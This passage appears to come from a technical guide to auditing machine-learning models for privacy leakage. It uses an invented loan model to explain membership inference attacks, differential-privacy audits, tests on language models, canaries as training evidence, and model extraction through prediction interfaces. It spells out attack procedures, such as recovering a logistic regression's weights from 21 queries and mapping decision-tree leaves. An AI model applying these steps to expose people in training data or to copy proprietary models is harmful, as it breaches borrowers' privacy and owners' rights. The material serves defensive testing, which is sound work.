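Zarifzadeh and colleagues proposed RMIA in 2024 as an alternative that needs less computation. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares its formula with LiRA's. RMIA divides the target model's probability for the true outcome by the average probability from the reference models (the RMIA term for shadow models). For the defaulter, the average of 0.04 and 0.20 is 0.12, so her ratio is 0.1824 / 0.12, or about 1.5. The tester then computes the same ratio for a few thousand other people from the population. Her score is the share of those people whose ratio is lower than hers by at least a set margin.

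RMIA's average takes fewer models to estimate than LiRA's two means and two standard deviations. On the standard network of Chen and colleagues, RMIA found 9.44% of members and LiRA found 2.50%, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But Chen and colleagues trained only five shadow models, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation, so this comparison is weak evidence of which attack is stronger when the tester can train hundreds.

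RMIA also discards information. Niu and colleagues point out that it ignores the narrower spread of answers on training members, and that it counts each comparison as a win or a loss, regardless of the margin. This counting may explain why, in Chen and colleagues' tables for CIFAR-10, RMIA found 0.00% of members at the strict false-positive rate while LiRA found 1.38%. If many records beat every record they are compared with, they all tie at the top score, and no threshold can separate them.

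### When the interface returns only a decision

Hiding the probabilities weakens these attacks without stopping them. Shokri and colleagues attacked their own 100-class shopping network and got 92% of membership decisions right with the full list of probabilities and 66% with only the predicted label. On the hospital data, the figures were 83% and 73%. The labels still revealed membership partly because the networks put members and non-members into different wrong classes. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place only reduced the attack's accuracy on the shopping data to 89%.

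The crudest label-only attack calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. Yeom and colleagues proved that, averaged over training sets, this attack's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by exactly the gap between the model's training and test accuracy. Chen and colleagues' standard network has a 38-point gap, so the attack would be right about 69% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. It would be nearly useless against the loan model, which has similar training and test accuracy and only two classes.

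It also can't find the unusual defaulter. The lender approves anyone below 0.20, so she is approved whether the model outputs 0.04 or 0.1824. A more patient attacker could raise the debt on her form in small steps and count how many it takes before the answer changes to "declined". It takes far fewer steps from 0.1824 than from 0.04. He would need shadow models to estimate how many steps to expect, and dozens of queries for each person, which the web-form applicant can't make with only three applications.

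### Counting the people who are exposed

The tester scores all 40,000 of the invented lender's records with LiRA and uses half of each group, 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, only to set the threshold. On the other half, the attack flags 150 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members, a true-positive rate of 1.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The plan allowed a true-positive rate of at most 0.5%, so the loan model fails its membership test.

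Balanced accuracy would have hidden this result. The attack correctly classifies 1.5% of the members and 99.9% of the non-members, which averages to 50.7%. Readers given only this figure would conclude that the attack is hardly better than a coin toss, although it is much better for the 150 people it flags. A loss threshold on the same model, set to flag 10 non-members, flags 11 members, because the lowest losses belong to ordinary borrowers whom any model would score correctly.

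The 1.5% is an average over people with very different risks. Jälkö and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aerni and colleagues in which an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate identified 4% of members on average but identified some records 99.9% of the time. In August 2026, Knolle and colleagues reported in *Nature* similarly unequal risks from medical AI. An owner who has promised privacy to everyone in the table has to look at the most exposed records, and a tester can begin by listing the 150.

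The false-positive rate has to be low because an attacker who accuses many people wrongly has learned little about any of them. How low depends on how many of the candidates really are members:

| Candidates checked | Members among them | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 (50%) | 150 | 10 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 15 | 99 | 13% |

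Both rows use the same attack on the same invented model. If a broker checks a list of people and knows that half of them borrowed from this lender, but not which half, he can rely on the attack's positive results. If he checks a whole town, seven out of eight positive results are wrong. Published tests nearly always use equal numbers of members and non-members, so their precision figures don't apply to an attacker who starts with a much wider list.

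### Differential privacy, and how an audit checks it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a training procedure's output. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set A of possible outputs,

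P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ.

The parameter ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions.

The limit on membership attacks follows almost at once. Let D include the borrower and D′ leave her out, and let A be all the models on which a given attack would flag her. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and the one on the right its false-positive rate (FPR):

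TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of the members. In an earlier bound by Yeom and colleagues, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is at most e^ε − 1, which is 1.72 at ε = 1. The difference between two rates can never exceed 1, so their bound doesn't constrain any attack at this ε.

An audit runs the inequality backwards. It measures the two rates and computes the smallest ε that could have allowed them:

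ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR).

For the loan model this gives log(0.01499 / 0.001), or about 2.7. If a software supplier had promised the lender ε = 1, this result would be evidence that the promise was false. A result below 1 wouldn't show that the promise was true, because a better attack might find more members.

Differential privacy guarantees do fail in practice. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy, including the widely used Opacus and Diffprivlib, and found 13 violations. Their method runs the code on two datasets that differ in one record, with the same random numbers, and checks whether any intermediate value changes that shouldn't. This shows a developer where the error is, which a membership attack on the finished output can't do.

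### What one trained model can tell the tester

The counts of 150 and 10 are subject to chance. The standard 95% confidence intervals are 1.27% to 1.76% for the true-positive rate and 0.05% to 0.18% for the false-positive rate. A careful auditor uses the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate in these intervals, which reduces the bound on ε from 2.7 to about 1.9. That would still contradict the promise of ε = 1, but not a promise of ε = 2.

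These intervals treat the 10,000 members as independent trials, although all of them went through the same training run. If that run overfit more than usual, their scores all rose together. Two loans to the same household may also affect each other, because the trees that fit one also fit the other. The real uncertainty could therefore be larger than the intervals suggest, and a single model isn't enough to measure how much larger. Training hundreds of target models would make that possible, but few owners will pay to do so for a large network.

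One-run auditing, which Steinke and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one trained model and replaces the assumption with randomness that the auditor controls. Before training, the auditor flips a fair coin for each of, say, 1,000 records, and includes the record only if the coin lands heads. After training, the attacker guesses the coins he is surest about. Under ε-differential privacy, even someone who knows the finished model and all the other coins can guess a given coin correctly with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The records may still influence one another, but this ceiling holds for each guess whatever the other coins were, so the auditor can use ordinary coin-tossing arithmetic. (A positive δ adds a small correction.)

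At ε = 1, each of the attacker's guesses has at most a 73% chance of being right. If the attacker guesses 100 coin flips and gets 94 right, the chance of doing that well if the ε = 1 guarantee held is less than one in a million. The invented lender could have prepared for this test by flipping a coin for each of the 40,000 records to decide whether to include it, instead of drawing exactly 20,000.

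Jälkö and colleagues call the reliability of one-run auditing "fundamentally limited" and cite two papers from 2025 on the point. One difficulty is that each record gets only one trial. The audit can refute a claim about the training procedure, but it can't measure how often a particular borrower would be exposed if the lender trained the model again.

### Reliability studies from 2026

Jälkö and colleagues found two errors in the usual way of running LiRA, and both tend to make models look more exposed than they are. They tested on census data as well as images, so their results are directly relevant to tabular models.

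The first error comes from drawing every training set from the same limited pool. In the loan test, each shadow model trains on 20,000 of the same 40,000 records, so any two share about 10,000. Their answers therefore vary less than those of models trained on fresh samples. The variance is multiplied by roughly 1 − *N*/*N*₊, where *N* is the size of a training set and *N*₊ the size of the pool. Here that factor is one half, which makes the distance between the two normal curves look about 1.4 times as large as it should relative to their spread. If a model trained on a borrower's record really gives her a higher value than one trained without it 69% of the time, the test will put that figure at 76%.

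The simple correction divides the measured variances by the factor. On the census data, it overcorrected when the training sets made up much of the pool, because some of the variation comes from the training algorithm rather than the sample. Repeating the test with two pool sizes, while keeping the training sets the same size, separates the two sources but requires many more shadow models. The correction suits the broker because he doesn't hold the lender's whole pool, whereas an attacker who did would benefit from the smaller spread.

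The second error comes from applying one threshold to everyone. A false-positive rate of 0.1% across all non-members can hide very uneven individual rates. The 10 false accusations in the loan test could all come from 100 unusual people who each have a 10% chance of being flagged, while everyone else has no chance. Testers can correct this by subtracting from each person's value the mean of that person's values under models trained without them, dividing by the standard deviation of those values, and applying the threshold to the result. With only 64 shadow models, this correction came close to the average that Jälkö and colleagues obtained by testing each record separately with 4,096. The uncorrected method overestimated that average in every setting they tried.

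Niu and colleagues propose an attack, PL-MIA, which combines LiRA's ratio with RMIA's comparison against other people. It uses the strength of each comparison instead of counting how many favor membership. They report that it raises the true-positive rate by over 25% at low false-positive rates. It also calculates the threshold from theory, without held-back records. I would hesitate to rely on that threshold in an audit, because the calculation assumes normally distributed scores, and an owner who has held-back records can count the false positives directly.

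Chen and colleagues compared attacks across datasets, network designs and training methods, and concluded that the gap between training and test accuracy is a consistent sign of exposure. Their tables mostly support this for balanced accuracy, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate, a network with a smaller gap can be more exposed. At that rate, an attack that sets a separate confidence threshold for each class identified 0.36% of the training images of a CIFAR-10 network with a gap of 10.9 points. The same attack identified 6.24% of the training images of a network trained on 100 categories of larger photographs, which had a gap of only 4.5 points.

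Some of that 6.24% may come from the test's design. In audit mode, testers choose the settings on the same records they then score, which inflates the result of an attack with a hundred thresholds to adjust. That attack's balanced accuracy on that network fell from 63% to 56% in attack mode. The advice to use RMIA when false accusations would do serious harm also fits only some of the results. RMIA led on the standard network, but the per-class attack found more members on the 100 categories of larger photographs and on a network trained with privacy noise.

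### How a membership test goes wrong

A faulty test can overstate or understate how much a model reveals, and the tester can rarely tell which from the final figure, but most faults are visible elsewhere in the data. In the loan test, a borrower who refinanced may appear once among the members and once among the non-members. The attack flags both records, and the tester counts a false positive, although the model did train on that person. The tester would find this error in a few minutes by checking the 10 flagged non-members by hand.

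| Fault | Effect on the result | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Members and non-members differ in something else, such as the year of the loan | Too high | A classifier that sees only the 20 features, and none of the model's answers, can tell the groups apart |
| The same person is in both groups | Usually too low | Flagged non-members have near-identical twins among the members |
| The tester tuned the attack on the records used for the result | Too high | The result drops on records kept aside until the end |
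| The shadow models differ from the target, for example in software version or tree depth | Usually too low | Non-members' standardised values don't centre on 0 with a spread of about 1 |
| Many records tie at the top score | Too low at strict rates | A tiny change in the threshold takes the false positives from 60 to none |
| The training run was unusual | Either way | Retraining on a new random split moves the result well outside its confidence interval |
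| The attack code has a bug | Usually too low | The attack also finds nobody in the deliberately overfitted copy |

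## Membership tests on language models, and what a positive result proves

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Its loss on a passage is the average negative log probability of the passage's tokens. A membership tester can treat a passage as a record and look for an unusually low loss, as with a loan, but the signal is usually much weaker. Training a boosted-tree model uses the unusual defaulter's record again for every new tree. A language model trains on billions or trillions of tokens, and typically adjusts its parameters to a given web page about once before training on millions of others.

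What counts as a member is also less clear for language models. Web pages contain text quoted or copied from one another, so a developer who leaves out a news report may still train on fifty slightly different versions of it. LiRA compares models trained with and without a record. It needs dozens of these shadow (or reference) models, and few testers can afford to train even one extra copy of a large language model.

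### Results on pre-training data

Because retraining takes so much computation, researchers first tried attacks that don't need it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on Pythia, a public family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is also public and has a held-out test set. One attack used only the model's loss on a passage, and another used only the passage's least likely tokens. The other three adjusted for how predictable the passage is by comparing its loss with its compressed size, a second language model's loss, or the loss on slightly altered copies.

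AUC measures an attack's success as the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The best attack on the largest model reached 0.558 on the Pile as a whole, and no attack exceeded 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub.

Duan and colleagues then looked for reasons. In another family of models, attacks improved steadily with more passes over the data, which suggests that a text is harder to detect when the model trains on it only once. Overlap between held-out texts and the training data also seemed to matter. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in held-out medical papers also appeared in the training data. When the team kept only held-out papers with an overlap of 20% or less, one attack's AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.792, although this selection also made the held-out papers unlike the training papers. Overlap can't be the whole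 explanation, because GitHub had the highest overlap, 77%, and was still the easiest source to attack.

These results didn't settle whether the attacks were poor or the models had retained very little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the strong but computationally expensive attack, LiRA, with 128 reference models per attack. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a public web collection. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool of texts.

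LiRA did better than guessing, but not by much. With one pass over the data and the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, its AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size, with 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the one with a billion. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones leaked more. The billion-parameter model's lower AUC in the first comparison is not evidence that size protects, because the larger models there also trained on more text.

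Repetition made a bigger difference. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes. Sources that a developer repeats several times in training are therefore likely to be more exposed.

Even the texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be members were often non-members. In a pool where half the texts were members, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts on a 140-million-parameter model were members. If only one text in ten had been a member, nearly four in five of the texts flagged this way would have been non-members. Changing the order of the training data could also reverse the result for a text. None of the 713 members was practically recoverable. An attacker who already had the first 50 tokens of the easiest one would need about 230,000 attempts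 for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. A tester concerned about the model reciting its training data therefore needs a separate test for that.

### Fine-tuned models

Most owners fine-tune an existing language model rather than pre-train one. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset of their own. Suppose the invented lender fine-tunes an assistant on 20,000 of the 40,000 case notes its loan officers have written, with several passes over each note. The small dataset and the repetition make membership easier to detect. Testing a fine-tuned model also takes less computing, because every reference model can start from the same pre-trained model. If one fine-tuning run takes an hour, 64 runs take less than three days on one machine.

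Recent measurements are scarce. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Even, Berenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 70 million parameters on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, and used the other half as non-members. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. A simple loss attack reached an AUC of about 0.6. Duan and colleagues had measured 0.503 for a loss attack on the pre-training data of a Pythia model of the same size. The difference is in the expected direction, but it comes from one very small model and short texts. LiRA might find considerably more.

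Even and colleagues then kept the same model and attack but took their non-members from the second Trump administration instead. The AUC rose above 0.95 because the two administrations write differently and the attack detected the difference, not because the model had memorised anything more.

### Benchmarks that need no model

Many early tests of language models had this flaw. Developers often keep their data secret or train on all of it, so researchers had to assemble members and non-members afterwards, usually using texts from before and after the training cutoff date. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight such benchmarks in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They built "blind" classifiers that use only the texts and never query the model, and these beat the best published attack on all eight. Five of the results are below.

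| Benchmark | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from after 2023 began | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Research papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
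| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions | Captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The blind classifiers used crude methods. In the first arXiv benchmark, the classifier labelled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Even a one-month gap was detectable. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a term from one conference's submission template.

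When a blind classifier beats the published attacks on a benchmark, that benchmark can't separate leakage from a difference in dates. The result doesn't prove that the attacks detected no leakage, because most of the blind classifiers were trained on labelled examples from the benchmark, while many of the attacks used none. Duan and colleagues measured how much a difference in dates can raise an attack's score. Their best attack on the largest Pythia model scored 0.579 on Wikipedia with a proper held-out set, and 0.796 when the non-members were articles created from August 2023 onwards.

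A tester should run the blind check before sending the model a single query:

1. Turn each text into a list of word counts and train a simple classifier to separate members from non-members, using 80% of each group.
2. Apply it to the remaining 20%, and rotate the groups until every text has had its turn. The AUC should be close to 0.5.
3. Keep all texts by one author or about one customer on the same side of the split. When Das and colleagues separated the authors in BookMIA, the blind AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, so part of the first figure came from recognising names and styles.
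4. Search for rare words and phrases that occur almost only in members. Groups can match on average and still differ in their unusual texts, which are the ones that count at a strict false-positive rate.

Suppose the invented lender uses this year's case notes as members and next year's as non-members. Its attack scores 0.74, and a classifier using only word counts scores 0.71. The attack's score is then almost no evidence about the model, and the lender should start again by randomly splitting one year's notes into members and non-members before fine-tuning.

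### Correcting for a difference in the data

An outside evaluator can't go back and split the data. Even and colleagues offer a correction for this case, based on methods for medical studies. They define memorisation as the causal effect of including a text in the training data on the model's score for that text. Retraining many times, and flipping a coin each time to decide whether to include a text, is a randomised trial. In one-run auditing, all the included texts shape the same model, so it is a trial in which the participants affect each other, as when vaccinated people protect their neighbours. Testing a finished model on texts collected afterwards is an observational study, where something other than inclusion in the training data may explain the result.

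For the observational case, a classifier first estimates the probability π that a text with given features is a member. Each non-member then gets the weight

π / (1 − π).

A non-member that looks 80% likely to be a member counts four times, and one that looks 20% likely counts a quarter. This weighting makes the non-members resemble the members, and the tester then compares the scores again. On the White House titles, the weighting lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, in line with the proper held-out half. On photographs with noise added mostly to the non-members, the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.63, and a fair comparison gave 0.65. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the weighting removed most of the apparent leakage of arXiv papers, GitHub code and medical papers.

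The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of member text must have had a reasonable chance of appearing among the non-members. A text with π = 0.99 gets a weight of 99, so a few odd texts can determine the result. The correction is therefore least reliable where the bias is largest, and WikiMIA, where word counts alone identify nearly all the members, is close to the worst case.

Even and colleagues also study how much the texts' influence on each other affects one-run tests. They prove that this influence hardly changes a loss attack's average result if training is stable, meaning that replacing one record barely changes the model's loss on others. They also show that this can fail for models with few parameters relative to the number of records tested.

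### Membership as evidence in a dispute

An author or publisher may want to use a membership attack to show that a company trained a model on their work. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes an audit before deployment, where the owner plays both attacker and defender, from a claim about a real model that its owner may contest. To win a contested claim, the accuser has to convince a judge that the attack would rarely give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the work.

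Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that these attacks can't prove a large commercial model was trained on a particular text, because the accuser can't measure the relevant false-positive rate. That rate is how often the attack would flag the text if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring it requires retraining the model without the text, but the accuser doesn't know the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford the training anyway.

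Testing an attack on other texts with the existing model does not reliably show how often it would falsely flag the text in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that has a low loss on half of all models trained without it, while every other unseen text has a high loss. An attack that treats low loss as evidence of training would falsely flag that text on half of those models, but a check on the other unseen texts would find no false positives.

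Some researchers have proposed testing whether a model was trained on a published text by comparing the text with its unpublished drafts, but a model can favor the published version because other web pages discuss it. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" equally likely. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to a draft about Leo Osborne, because it was trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter.

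Membership inference attacks also misclassify near-copies of training texts. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, and that a defendant could use this to discredit the evidence in court. Duan and colleagues found that an attack can also miss lightly edited training text. They replaced 5% of the tokens in arXiv training passages with tokens of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine non-members, the attack flagged only 4% of the edited passages. An accuser could therefore get a positive result for a text the developer never used, or a negative result for one that was lightly edited before the developer used it.

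Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead. One is the canary, a random string that the data owner plants in a text before releasing it. The owner draws the string from a large set X, keeps the rest of the set, and later ranks all the strings by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the planted string, it is no more likely than any other to come near the top, so

P(planted string ranks in the top *k*) ≤ *k* / |X|.

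Suppose the invented lender sends its case notes to a software supplier whose contract forbids training on them. The lender picks one of 1,000 possible codes at random and hides it in the notes. If the supplier's model later assigns that code the third-highest probability of the 1,000, the chance of it ranking that high without training on the notes is at most 0.3%. The lender doesn't have to retrain a model or know what other data the supplier used, but it does need an interface that returns token probabilities. A poor rank wouldn't prove that the supplier kept to the contract, because a model can train on a code once and retain no measurable trace of it.

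Watermarks work similarly. The owner uses a secret key to favour certain words throughout the text, and later tests whether the model's output shows the same pattern. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can work even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. The remaining option is to get the model to produce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. So many continuations are plausible that an exact match is very unlikely to be luck, provided the accuser hasn't tried a huge number of prompts. This method only works for texts that the model can reproduce, and Hayes and colleagues found none among the texts that LiRA had ranked highest.

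Even and colleagues' correction doesn't answer this argument. It requires a set of texts already known to be members, and it estimates average memorisation over many texts, so it can't show that a particular article was a member. The argument doesn't affect white-hat tests, however. Zhang and colleagues count privacy evaluations and audits of differential privacy among the sound uses of membership attacks, because the tester controls the data and can retrain the model.

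### Is the threat realistic?

An owner may still ask whether any outsider would succeed. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) sets five conditions that must all hold before an attack counts as a genuine threat. The last column applies them to the invented loan model, where LiRA identified 1.5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

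| Condition | Requirement | Invented loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | The training data cover a whole population, matching records don't differ in the secret value, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | Not met: most borrowers in the country have no loan here |
| No overfitting | Training accuracy is at most 10 points above test accuracy | Met |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy is within 5% of the best known | Unclear: there is no public benchmark for a private loan book |
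| Reliable inference | Some members found at a false-positive rate near zero, and at least 95% of accusations right when 10% of candidates are members | Not met: 62.5% of accusations are right |
| Feasible cost | Few extra models and queries; two or more extra models count as high cost | Not met on paper: 128 shadow models |

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and left language models for later work. Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information to assess overfitting met that condition, and 16 of the 61 met the reliability condition. No combination met all four conditions that concern the attack and its target. They conclude that model owners who use differential privacy are giving up accuracy to stop a weak threat.

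The review is convincing about how researchers have tested these attacks, but less convincing about what the attacks can do. If a published attack was tested on an overfitted model, we don't know how it would perform on one that generalizes well. The cost condition counts extra models but ignores their size, and training 128 copies of the invented loan model takes about two hours.

The first condition also seems too strict for some datasets. Jebreel and colleagues argue that a person can deny being in an incomplete dataset, because someone outside it might share the known facts. But in the earlier disease registry example, hardly anyone else would match the man's full medical record, so membership would reveal his diagnosis even if the registry covered only a tenth of all patients.

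The main argument for testing anyway is the risk to individuals. Chen and colleagues define this risk in medicine and finance as an attacker's ability to identify any one person with high certainty. Jebreel and colleagues object that the people an attack flags tend to change when the owner retrains the model. An owner can check this by retraining on several random splits and seeing whom the attack flags repeatedly. But the deployed model comes from a single run, and the people it exposes are at risk even if another run would not have exposed them.

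The risk to a particular deployment depends largely on what membership reveals and how much the attacker already knows. The broker's accusations against the invented lender's borrowers reach 95% precision only if at least 56% of the people on his list are borrowers. The attacker also needs scores from the interface and data similar enough to train useful shadow models. If he lacks these, or if revealing membership is harmless, the lender has little reason to accept a less accurate model for the sake of privacy. If the lender has promised its customers differential privacy, it still has to run the test, because a positive result can reveal a broken guarantee even when no outsider could have carried out the attack.

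## Testing how cheaply a model can be copied through its interface

What counts as a copy depends on what the attacker wants it for. A rival of the invented lender needs a model that predicts defaults well, preferably without the lender's mistakes. A fraudster who wants to get a false application approved needs a model that makes the same mistakes, because he plans to exploit them. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls the rival's aim accuracy and the fraudster's aim fidelity, which is how often a surrogate gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong.

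Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If each gives the right answer for 90% of applicants, they could disagree on as many as 20%. Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that on many prediction tasks, several models reach almost the same accuracy while relying on different features.

An attacker's strictest aim is to recover the model's parameters, but for many neural networks this is impossible from the answers alone. Each unit, or neuron, in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a result. In the most common design, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker can't distinguish the two versions by querying them. The best an attacker can do is build a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same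 answer as the original to every possible input. Simpler models don't have this ambiguity.

### Solving for a logistic regression

The loan model's predecessor, a logistic regression, is the easiest target. If *p* is the probability of default, **x** the applicant's 20 features, **w** the 20 weights and *b* a constant (the intercept), the model obeys

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w** · **x** + *b*.

The attacker chooses **x** and the interface returns *p*, so each query gives him one linear equation in 21 unknowns. He can solve for all the unknowns with 21 queries, provided no applicant he submits is a weighted mix of the others.

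The simplest way is to submit one reference applicant and then change one field at a time. Suppose the reference applicant scores 0.1200, which corresponds to log-odds (the left-hand side of the equation) of −1.992. With one more missed payment, the score is 0.1680 and the log-odds are −1.600. The difference, 0.39, is the weight of a missed payment. Nineteen more changes give the other weights, and the reference applicant's own score then gives the intercept. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents a quote, the 21 quotes needed to copy the model cost $10.50.

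Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regressions trained on public datasets by querying them. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. Differential privacy doesn't prevent the attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a training procedure that sets every weight to zero regardless of the data is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover the weights by solving for them.

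They also ran the attack on Amazon's prediction service, against models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 149 seconds and cost 15 cents. It required 1,485 queries, including those used to work out how Amazon had sorted numbers into ranges before applying the weights. A similar method worked on small neural networks, although the attacker has to fit the parameters numerically because the equations no longer have an algebraic solution. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 99.96% of test cases.

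### What rounding the score changes

Rounding a probability *p* to two decimals changes it by up to 0.005. A small change δ in *p* changes the log-odds by about δ / (*p*(1 − *p*)), so the same rounding adds more error to the attacker's equations when *p* is close to 0 or 1.

| True probability | Largest log-odds error, two decimals | Largest log-odds error, four decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
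| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

When scores are rounded to two decimals, the attacker in the example sees 0.12 and 0.17 and computes a weight of 0.41 for a missed payment, close to the true 0.39. Rounding causes larger relative errors for features with small weights. If each extra 1,000 of debt adds 0.02 to the log-odds, the score rises from 0.1200 to 0.1221, but the interface shows 0.12 both times, so the weight appears to be zero. The attacker can recover most of the weight by adding 10,000 of debt instead, which raises the displayed score to 0.14 and gives a weight of 0.018 per 1,000.

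He can get a more accurate equation by finding the amount of debt at which the displayed probability changes from 0.12 to 0.13. The true probability there is 0.125, so the equation has almost no rounding error. Finding each point by repeated halving takes about 12 queries, so 21 equations take about 250 queries and cost $125 instead of $10.50. Rounding makes the copy about 12 times as expensive, though still very cheap.

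Tramèr and colleagues' measurements fit this arithmetic. For regression models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only the predicted class.

An attacker can find a linear model's line between approval and refusal even if the interface returns only decisions. The attacker searches for applicants who fall exactly on that line, a method that Lowd and Meek introduced for spam filters. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with this method, some 50 times as many as when the interface returned probabilities. For the old loan model, the method would reveal that a missed payment counts as much as about 20,000 of extra debt. It wouldn't reveal anyone's probability of default, because many models with different probabilities have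 the same line.

### Following the paths of a decision tree

A single decision tree scores an applicant through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 42,000, rather than with a smooth formula that an attacker could solve. The tests lead to an end point, called a leaf, and everyone in the same leaf gets the same score. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that a score with several decimals can therefore identify the leaf, and used this to build a "path-finding" attack.

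Suppose a lender used a single decision tree, and an applicant with an income of 50,000 scores 0.1137. The attacker changes only the income. The score is 0.3052 at zero and 0.0618 at 200,000, so the tree must split on income somewhere in between. He repeatedly halves the ranges between these incomes and finds that the score changes at 42,000 and at 90,000. He does the same with every other field to get all the conditions for the leaf that returns 0.1137. Each new score he finds belongs to another leaf, which he maps in the same way, until no new scores appear.

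The method fails where two leaves share a score, because the attacker can't see the question that separates them. Tramèr and colleagues copied one tree from BigML, a commercial prediction service, that had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, and their copy matched it on 92.5% of test cases. BigML also accepted queries with blank fields and returned the answer stored at the point where the tree needed the missing value. This let the researchers work down from the top of the tree, and their copy then matched in every test case.

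| Tree on BigML, 2016 | Leaves | Queries with complete forms | Queries with blanks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 26 | 1,722 | 1,150 |
| E-mail importance | 109 | 12,888 | 4,081 |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 101,057 | 29,609 |

These counts belong to the services of 2016, but the lesson about blank fields applies to any interface that accepts them.

Path-finding doesn't work directly on the invented loan model because the model adds up the outputs of several hundred trees, so a score no longer identifies a leaf. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such combined models would be harder to extract, though they didn't test any. However, an owner should check whether every tree contains only one question. If so, each field contributes to the log-odds independently of the others, and an attacker can map the fields one at a time. With 300 trees and 12 queries per question, that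 takes about 3,600 queries, well within the broker's 10,000. When the trees contain several questions in a row, the effect of one field depends on the values of the others, so mapping fields one at a time fails.

### Training a surrogate on the answers

For larger models, attackers usually collect answers and train a surrogate on them, which doesn't require knowing what type of model they are copying. The broker could start by submitting 2,000 of his client files to the partner API and training his own boosted-tree model to predict the returned scores. He would then find applicants his surrogate scores close to the approval limit of 0.20, submit those, and retrain on the larger set. Researchers call this active selection, and it concentrates queries where the surrogate is most likely to get the decision wrong.

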